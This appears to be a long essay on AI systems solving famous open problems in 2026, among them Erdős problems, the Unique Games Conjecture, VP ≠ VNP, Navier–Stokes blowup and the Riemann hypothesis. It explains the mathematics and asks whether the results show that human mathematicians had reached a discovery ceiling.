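Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a small cash prize. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before AI contributed much, 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved", some because people rediscovered old proofs. Putting the questions where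 mathematicians could see them was apparently enough to settle quite a few.

Early AI results followed the same pattern. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that a model had gone through 700 problems marked "open" and found solutions to 13, but nine of the solutions were already in the literature. A few weeks earlier, two amateurs had announced what they thought was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. Within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had published an answer in 1977.

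Terence Tao and three colleagues ran a broader test with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes short programs and improves them by trial and error. They gave it 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, thought that an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, whereas the team needed a day or two. At three months each, the 23 improvements would have taken experts nearly six years, which is a lot of labour saved but isn't evidence of a human limit.

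A problem can also stay open for a long time without getting much attention, so its age is a poor guide to how much work has gone into it. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov proposed a fast way to find the lowest point of a function, and for 42 years nobody could prove that it always settles on an answer. Ernest Ryu, who had tried a few times before, proved a simplified version with ChatGPT in about 12 hours and the full result a few days later. Ryu guessed that he knew ten people who would very much appreciate a solution.

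### The unit distance problem

Nobody could call the unit distance problem neglected. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a plane. A square grid does well if you choose the distance carefully. The number 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so, counting all signs and orders, a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, and there are about 8n pairs, since each pair belongs to two points. Larger grids allow larger numbers with more such sums, but the gain is slow. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could beat

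n^(1 + o(1))

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. Mathematicians generally believed this.

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved it. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. According to OpenAI, the proof starts from Erdős's grid. Mathematicians can describe this grid using the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where i is the square root of −1. In that system, 65 factorizes as (1 + 8i)(1 − 8i). The model used more elaborate number systems, which algebraic number theorists study for other reasons.

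The tools were therefore in the literature, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Daniel Litt called the result the only interesting one that AI had so far produced autonomously.

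People could plausibly have found this counterexample. Most experts thought the conjecture was true, so they had little reason to look for one, and finding it took knowledge of two distant subjects, whose connection a specialized profession is likely to miss. Once the proof existed, mathematicians had no great trouble with it. They streamlined the argument, substantially improved the result within weeks, and used related techniques to disprove the real-number version of another old conjecture about sums and products. The version for whole numbers is still open.

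### The release of 6 October 2026

On 28 August OpenAI began training a new model, and by 21 September it had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company released 722 papers on 372 problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release in *On mass-produced math*.

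| October release, as of 10 October | Number | Share of the 372 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | About 234 | 63% |
| Solved in special cases | About 100 | 27% |
| With a complete proof in Lean | About 156 | 42% |
| Settled by a counterexample | 78 | 21% |
| Proofs repaired | 14 | 4% |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 | 1% |

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, then the company's most expensive public service. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this would cost between $100 and $1,000.

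OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. It got a result on about 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. In his first reaction, published in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected problems or how often it failed. OpenAI did publish statistics on its attempts, which answers his complaint about failures. But outsiders can't treat 9% as the model's success rate on open problems in general without knowing how OpenAI selected the 4,000.

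The model may have had a higher success rate on famous problems than on obscure ones. Leech and colleagues count 90 results among the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. If OpenAI tried all 500, the model made progress on 18% of them, compared with about 8% of the other 3,500. This comparison is shaky, since OpenAI may have put more resources into famous problems, and it certainly went beyond its standard procedure for at least one of them. Still, the result is difficult to reconcile with the idea that AI mostly succeeds on problems people have neglected, because its success rate should then have been lowest on the famous ones.

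Specialists had the same impression. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in group theory on the list, though not the Whitehead conjecture. Wu had tried many times to solve one of them, about an object called Thompson's group F, with ChatGPT and got nowhere. But none of the October results solved a Millennium Prize Problem, as The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) notes, although the same model had already settled the one on Navier–Stokes. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that when OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems "without success".

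Tests by outsiders avoid some of the selection problem, because the people choosing the questions don't know which ones a model will solve. For First Proof, mathematicians choose ten research-level questions whose answers models are unlikely to have seen. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven right in June 2026. Such tests measure reliability better than a company's list does, but their questions are much easier than a famous conjecture.

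### The Unique Games Conjecture

The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about puzzles with many unknowns and many constraints. Each unknown can take one of k values, and each constraint links two unknowns. A constraint is "unique" if choosing a value for either unknown leaves exactly one value for the other. With k = 7, one constraint might be x = 2y on a clock with seven hours, where 7 counts as 0. If y is 3, x has to be 6, and if y is 5, x has to be 3.

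When it is possible to satisfy every constraint, a solution is easy to find. Guess a value for one unknown, follow the consequences through the network, and if they clash, try the next of the k values. But if even 1% of the constraints have to fail, this method breaks down, because one bad link spoils everything that follows from it. The conjecture says that for any small numbers δ and ε, there is some k for which it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of puzzle:

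- puzzles where some choice of values satisfies at least a fraction 1 − δ of the constraints
- puzzles where no choice satisfies more than a fraction ε

If δ and ε are both 0.01, for instance, one puzzle is 99% solvable and the other is at most 1% solvable, and there is still no fast way to tell which you have. "NP-hard" means that a fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for thousands of others that most computer scientists believe have none.

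Khot's conjecture became important because of its consequences. Suppose you want to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but since the 1990s a fast method has guaranteed at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is also NP-hard. The same holds for a large class of problems whose best approximations all come from one technique, semidefinite programming. If the conjecture were proved, computer scientists could stop looking for better guarantees on all of them.

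People were still making progress on the Unique Games Conjecture when the AI proof arrived. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of a weaker version that specialists often describe as half of the conjecture. On 11 September 2026 Minzer began to get messages saying that OpenAI had a proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists then rushed to publish their own milestone result.

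The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career trying to prove the conjecture. The night the proof came out, she texted her first impressions to her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), who published them in *The Mathocalypse*. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

A code here is a way of writing down a value at great length so that a spot check can catch cheating. The standard choice, the long code, records the answer to every yes-or-no question about the value. For ten possible values there are 2^10, or 1,024, such questions. A noise test picks a question, changes its answer for a few of the ten values at random, and checks whether the recorded answers to the original and changed questions match. If each value has a 10% chance of being changed, a valid record passes 90% of the time, while many invalid ones pass noticeably less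 often. The long code's drawback is its length, and researchers had already developed a shorter code. Moshkovitz recognized neither code in OpenAI's proof, which uses "some crazy recursive construction".

The proof's main construction was new to an expert who had thought about little else for years, whereas in the unit distance result the model applied known tools in a new setting. This counts against the view that AI systems only recombine what people have written. But the proof's strangeness doesn't show that people could not have proved the theorem. Moshkovitz still suspects that there may be a proof that uses a more natural code, and if there is, human researchers might have found it.

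She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI system's help. Lean has accepted the proof, and Aaronson was "pretty sure" that it is valid. But as Leech and colleagues pointed out, nobody had yet confirmed by 10 October that the coded statements in the release matched the original problems. On 7 October Aaronson thought that almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human. The start of a comprehension ceiling would look like this, but one night is too short a test. A badly written paper is also hard for anyone to follow, and Moshkovitz expected to learn a lot from this one.

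### The November proofs

Seven weeks later, a result appeared that complexity theorists had wanted since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of getting a single number from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas look almost alike, but the determinant of an n × n table takes roughly n³ steps by the usual method, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2^n. For n = 30, that is about 27,000 steps for the determinant and a billion for the permanent.

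Leslie Valiant conjectured that this gap is unavoidable, and that no formula-like procedure of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. Specialists write this as VP ≠ VNP. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another later that day, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains. Both have been through Lean. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must be at least about

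exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. A fixed power n^k is the same as exp(k × log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k × log n however large k is. That is just enough to prove the conjecture, though it remains far below 2^n.

The method's final step is diagonalization, which mathematicians have used since the nineteenth century. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, the ambitious programme that complexity theorists had built around this question. This could mean that people had the essential tool all along but lacked the ability to use it, or that the field had put too much effort into the wrong approach, which would be closer to Smolin's complaint about string theory. It is too early to choose between these explanations, because the proofs also rely on a difficult compression step and Aaronson says he understands little of them so far.

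Matrix multiplication is another case of mistaken expectations. The schoolbook method multiplies two n × n tables in about n³ steps. Since 1969 people had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many were extremely confident that the limit was 2. OpenAI's model reached 9/4, or 2.25, in October and then proved on 24 November that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected a proof of any limit above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field. No researcher, however able, can reach an exponent of 2. But the proof that 9/4 is the limit is one of the better candidates for a result that people were nowhere near finding.

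The new algorithm for minimum spanning trees is a smaller advance. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The best earlier method without randomness took more than a fixed number of steps per link, but only by a factor that stays below 5 for any network that could physically exist. A method that used random choices had already removed this factor, and Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed it without randomness. They wrote that the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had then checked, simplified and clarified the work. Moshkovitz had once spent about two years on this problem. People could understand the answer without help, although they had needed help to find it.

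### Labour, breadth, speed and ability

None of these solutions shows by itself that people had reached a ceiling, because an AI system brings several advantages at once. The most obvious is the amount of work it can do. No group of mathematicians would work through 4,000 open problems, and a mathematician who failed on nine out of ten would have trouble keeping a job. Professional caution may also keep people away from famous problems they could solve. The amateurs who worked on Erdős problems found a similar effect in GPT-5.2, which made little progress when they told it a problem was open and did better when they led it to think the problem was easy.

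Breadth is another advantage. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric shape with an object from a distant subject, and he had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun. OpenAI's model used the trick and that paper in its solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". Sauer presumably had the ability to apply the trick to these problems himself but had not, and no one can keep up with every field where a trick might be useful.

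If a machine solves a problem in 2026, we can't tell from that whether people would have solved it in 2040 or never. Suppose a famous problem has a 2% chance of being solved each year. The chance that it is still open after 24 years, roughly the age of the Unique Games Conjecture, is 0.98^24, or about 62%. After 48 years it is still 38%. Lists of famous open problems also leave out everything that people have solved, so the problems that remain are those that are difficult or have gone unsolved by chance. We should therefore expect many problems within human reach to stay open for decades.

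The case for ability rests on the problems that people had worked on most. If only labour was missing, a modest amount of extra work should not have settled questions that had absorbed entire careers. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, or word fragments. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a typist about 200 hours at 60 words a minute, and 20 million would take about two working years. If the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was anywhere near this range, the model wrote less than Moshkovitz alone must have thought about the problem. The comparison is crude, because people don't think at typing speed and the hardest results may have taken far more computation than the average one. But it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for labour to be a good explanation.

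Results with weaker models also suggest that more tries by a less able solver are a poor substitute for a more able one, at least within the budgets people used. Wu's many attempts with an ordinary version of ChatGPT did not solve the problem about Thompson's group F, and the smaller models in the AlphaProof Nexus tests solved none of the nine Erdős problems. OpenAI measured how the success rate on the unit distance problem changed with the amount of computation. A useful next experiment would be to give an older model a thousand times as much computation and see whether it catches up.

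Ability was probably the binding constraint for the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP, if ability includes memory and a command of the literature. That is a weaker claim than saying humans had reached a discovery ceiling. People had proved half of the Unique Games Conjecture and were still publishing new results in the month before the AI proof came out. Aaronson says that many colleagues had been getting close to another of the October results, about the limits of simple quantum circuits. Henry Yuen spent a couple of years of graduate school on a problem about quantum games that OpenAI solved in August, and he counts what he did prove among his proudest work (Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*). A field at a ceiling shouldn't keep producing partial results like these, unless the last step is of a different kind from the earlier ones, which is possible but which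 nobody has shown for any of these problems.

### Records for elliptic curves

Labour explains much more in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. A simple geometric rule uses two solutions in fractions to produce a third. The rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number. Most curves have a rank of 0 or 1, and mathematicians don't know whether there is a maximum.

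In 2006 Noam Elkies pioneered a method of searching a family of curves with fairly high rank for exceptional members. He found a curve of rank at least 28, and no one reached 29 until 2024. Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve* contrasts those 18 years with the work of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which found curves of rank 30 and 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude beat the old record in days. By November 2026 AI-assisted searches had reached 32.

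These searches still used Elkies's technique. In November, Quanta Magazine presented the race as a sign of AI's current limits. That seems fair for this problem, because the AI systems took a human method further and faster than people had, and a larger team with more computers might have done much the same. Finding a curve of rank 33 would not settle whether ranks have an upper limit, since no finite list of examples can show that they don't. Answering that question will take a new idea that neither people nor AI systems have had so far.

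## Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

For two decades, Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture was the only solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians and AI systems solved two more within eleven weeks. The first was the Navier–Stokes problem, for which people already had a method that lacked one step. The second was the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians saw no way to begin solving.

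### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid such as water or air:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. A second equation, ∇ · u = 0, keeps the fluid's volume constant. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

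The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. A mathematician could win the prize by proving that this never happens, or by finding a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force that make it happen. The answer has little practical importance, because real fluids consist of molecules and can't reach infinite speed. In a post on 3 September, Tao (2026) wrote that neither answer would radically change how people model the weather.

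A fluid's limited energy does not by itself rule out a blowup. If a flow solves the equations without an outside force, so does a copy with half the width and double the speed. The copy goes through the same motions in a quarter of the time and has half the energy. If a flow could turn into such a copy in one second, the next copy would take a quarter of a second and the one after that a sixteenth. The fluid would go through infinitely many copies, each twice as fast as the last, in one and a third seconds without running out of energy.

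Tao (2014) made this difficulty precise in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* by constructing a modified version of the equations. Energy behaves the same way in this version and nearly all the same general estimates hold, but some solutions blow up. A proof that fluids stay smooth would therefore need to use some finer detail of the real equations.

### Simulations as data

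Most experts once expected the solutions to stay smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* dates the change in opinion to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated the Euler equations in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. The fluid's rate of rotation near the wall grew about 300 million-fold before the simulation reached its limits. Hou and Jiajie Chen later proved that a blowup of this kind occurs, using computers to track every possible numerical error.

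These simulations served much the same purpose as measurements in physics. They suggested which of two opposite statements was true and showed mathematicians where to look for a proof. Tao (2026) describes the mainstream approach as finding a promising candidate for a singularity with a simulation or a neural network, then trying to prove that it is a true singularity. A shortage of data can therefore hold up pure mathematics too, at least in this field, although a computer can supply the data far more cheaply than a collider.

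Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, found a way to do without simulations, using a technique Martínez-Zoroa developed in his 2021 doctoral dissertation. It starts with a smooth flow and adds a weak, finely rippled one on top. According to Tao (2026), the larger flow amplifies the ripples exponentially, but they barely affect it. Shortly before the blowup, the ripples take over and begin to amplify a still finer layer. Repeating this with infinitely many layers produces a singularity.

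Each layer needs a small extra outside force to balance the equations, and the total force has to be smooth. Suppose layer n has 10^n ripples per metre and needs a force of size 10^(−3n). The sum of the forces is then finite, but each derivative multiplies the nth term by about 10^n, so every layer adds about 1 to the third derivative and the total becomes infinite. For the total force to be smooth, the forces have to shrink faster than any fixed power of the number of ripples per metre grows. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made a version of the Euler equations blow up, but only with a rough force.

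### The proof of September 2026

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, took up this method with help from several AI models. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of a year. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Buckmaster called the first AI-written version the most horrendous proof he had ever read. They announced the result just before midnight on 7 September. That night Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, wrote that their method would very probably extend to Navier–Stokes and that it looked "very feasible" to finish the problem soon.

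Twelve hours later, OpenAI announced that it had finished the problem. About 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, had found a blowup with a smooth force in 88 hours, and another model had taken 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of computation at several million dollars, several times the prize. The agents' time adds up to about 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person, though an hour of an agent's time doesn't equal an hour of a mathematician's.

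OpenAI concedes that it started after hearing rumours of Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress. Buckmaster suspects that the company or its agents also benefited from work he and Alpöge had done using OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck denied this to reporters but agreed that the final proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Even if the denial is correct, a rumour that a method works is valuable, because a competitor can use it to decide which approach is worth millions of dollars of computing.

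The two teams disagree about credit, but both relied on a strategy that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had invented without AI. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called them the heroes of the story. The solution came only five years after the dissertation, while Andrew Wiles needed eight years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem after the decisive link appeared. Given this history, it is hard to argue that the problem was beyond human ability.

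However, people working without AI were not as close as Tao's remark suggests, because the advance he was describing had already used a great deal of AI. Córdoba said that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock" at OpenAI's announcement. They might have needed several more years to make the force smooth, and nobody can be sure they would have managed it.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) outlines the method. Buckmaster and Alpöge used a computer to build an approximate flow that keeps turning into smaller copies of itself, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. This was one of the routes experts had expected to work. With Matei Coiculescu, they also wrote a readable proof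 of the corresponding result for the Euler equations.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

A number near x has roughly a 1 in ln x chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances predicts about how many primes there are up to any number n. The Riemann hypothesis says that this prediction is never wrong by much more than √n. More exactly, for n above a few thousand, the error is always less than

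√n × ln n / (8π)

For n equal to a trillion, the limit on the error is about 1.1 million. The prediction is about 37,607,950,000 primes and the true number is 37,607,912,018, so the error is only about 38,000. No number of such checks could prove that the pattern never fails.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum converges when the real part of s is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½, so these zeros all lie on one vertical line. A zero with real part b causes an error of roughly n^b in the estimated number of primes up to n. When n is a trillion, the error is around a million if b is ½ and around a billion if b is ¾.

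### Two advances before the proof

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. A staff member who isn't a mathematician had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Told to try again, it ran about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, with little human input beyond encouragement. Only two copies developed the key ideas. The whole effort produced 31 million tokens.

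Claude combined a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with recent work by four other mathematicians. It set up a mathematical object in which zeros on the line correspond to positive directions and zeros off the line to negative ones, then used two totals to bound the number of directions. The basic inequality is that if a list of numbers adds up to T and their squares add up to Q, at least T²/Q of the numbers must be positive. For example, when T is 10 and Q is 15, T²/Q is about 6.7, so at least seven are positive.

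Anthropic didn't expect these techniques to prove the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, agreed in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, although he thought the result contained a real new idea. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would allow exceptions, because a few zeros out of infinitely many make up 0% of the total.

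OpenAI's October release included a much larger step. Its model proved that no zero is more than 3/8 from the line. Previously, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. Aaronson says in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that this result already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have.

### Stepanov's method

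On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how the primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He says the argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a similar problem, which André Weil had already solved.

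In that problem, whole numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock with p hours, where p is a prime. The number of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 1 then differs from p by at most 2√p, which is about 200 when p is near 10,000. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that is zero at each one. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, where a repeated root counts as many times as it repeats. If a polynomial of degree 101,000 has a tenfold root at every solution, there are at most 10,100 solutions.

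The more often the roots repeat, the better the bound, up to a point. If each root repeats m times, the error is roughly

p/m + m

leaving out constants. For p near 10,000, the error is about 1,010 when m is 10 and about 200 when m is 100, but goes back up to 1,010 when m is 1,000. The best choice is m = √p, and the square root in the final answer comes from this balance.

This doesn't carry over directly to ordinary primes, because mathematicians detect a repeated root by taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries, and each lift in the chain acts like one more repetition of a root. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which matches Stepanov's best choice of m.

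### What Alpöge and Claude each supplied

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Claude compiled the timeline in Alpöge's announcement. The timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, and its main dates, in simplified form, are as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 October | OpenAI releases an argument that rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions very close to 1. Alpöge recognizes it as Stepanov's method without repeated roots |
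| 9 October | A first substitute for repetition: certain derivatives on a special elliptic curve are divisible by high powers of a prime |
| From 19 October | Alpöge looks for a version, for ordinary primes, of an identity that proves Weil's theorem from the sign of one quantity |
| 20 October | The work switches to a weighted sum over prime powers |
| 16 November | The generalized hypothesis |

Alpöge says he supplied the direction. He saw the link with Stepanov, had two quite different ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and led Claude to the corresponding situation for ordinary primes. He had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant.

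Claude built out the long chain of arguments and did much of the technical work that turned vague intuitions into proofs. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he knows little about the kind of symmetric functions the last part depends on. The starting point was an argument from OpenAI's model, though OpenAI didn't present it as a route to the full hypothesis.

This division of credit is based on the account of one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. The number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage doesn't know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI systems and how much from access to better models and more computing power (Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*). An expert guided the model for weeks, unlike in most of OpenAI's October results, and it isn't clear that either the expert or the model could have finished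 alone.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, in 175,187 files totaling about 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that it was correct. The communities had made four checks, following Kevin Buzzard's list from the week before.

The first check was that the coded statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts had examined it long before anyone had a proof, so there is much less reason to worry about new definitions than with the classification of finite simple groups. Second, dozens of people confirmed that the code compiles. Third, two independent programs confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is identical to Mathlib's statement. Finally, several proof checkers, written by different people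 in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

A Lean check is informative only to the extent that the code matches what people read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem is still true, but the written argument needs its own check. Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because it has no written version.

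### Whether people can understand it

Claude did write a prose version. Alpöge said it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many news reports repeated the figure. He later admitted this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the true length as about 60,000 pages, which is still four times as long as the human proof of the classification.

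Maier (2026) wrote in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. A comprehension ceiling would produce this situation. But Alpöge had deliberately padded the text, expected most of it to be unnecessary, and predicted that short arguments would follow fairly soon.

The code got much shorter within days. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a new Lean proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 24 working years to read the original and five months to read the readable edition of the new proof. If the prose shrank by the same factor, it would be about 1,000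 pages long, shorter than the proof that filled the last gap in the classification. That is only a guess, since shorter code isn't always easier to follow.

Explanations are further behind. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, and that inequality from 13 statements that it doesn't yet prove. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). So specialists can outline the argument, but can't yet follow it in full or apply it to a related problem.

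Two weeks is a very short time to work through this proof. Mathematicians took about three years to work through Perelman's, which a person wrote. Aaronson expects this one to take years too, because people have to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

People have understood other AI proofs from the same autumn. Buckmaster and Alpöge called one write-up the worst in the history of mathematics, but they made much of it far more readable in only a few weeks. Tao had published a sketch of the argument about Siegel zeros by 19 October, less than two weeks after OpenAI released it, as he mentions in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026). These proofs were hard to read mainly because they were badly written. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis could instead be hard because it draws on so many parts of number theory that few people know them all. But a group of specialists could divide it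 up, as group theorists did with the classification of finite simple groups.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an unreadable proof isn't a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand. Their definition fits what mathematicians want from a proof, but it doesn't rule out a comprehension ceiling. Persiflage takes a more practical view, comparing the proof to a book that Alpöge has found and everyone can now try to read.

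### How near people were

Almost nobody expected a proof in 2026. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the predicted date was still in the 2040s in July and was around 2035 a week before the announcement. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't keep their predictions up to date, so informed opinion was probably somewhat closer. A predicted date of 2035 also leaves some chance of a proof in 2026. If there is a 50% chance of a proof within nine years, and the chance is the same every year, it is about 7% in any one year.

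Tao called OpenAI's October result the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). He still predicted only that people and AI might together prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. Claude did no better, putting the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%.

These errors are mostly evidence of how fast AI improved. To test for a discovery ceiling, we would need to know how long people would have taken without AI, but Tao's forecast explicitly included AI. The partial results suggest they would have taken a long time. After more than a century of work, people had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the critical line, but they had not ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width, however narrow, next to the line where the real part is 1.

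However, few people had worked directly on the hypothesis in the 167 years it went unproved, because most serious mathematicians regarded an attempt as a waste of time. Nearly all the mathematics that the proof uses already existed, including Stepanov's method, which had been available for 57 years. The field lacked someone who could see how to adapt that method and who knew enough of the rest of number theory to complete the proof. Ability, including breadth of knowledge, therefore seems to have been the limiting factor, as it probably was for the Unique Games Conjecture.

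In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates predicts that people will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook them in mathematics. He may be right, but AI can overtake people who have not reached their limit.

### Masullo's manuscript

There may even be a human proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Masullo wrote it without AI, and the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026) reports that the work took 12 years. Vakil had planned to give Masullo another year to polish the manuscript.

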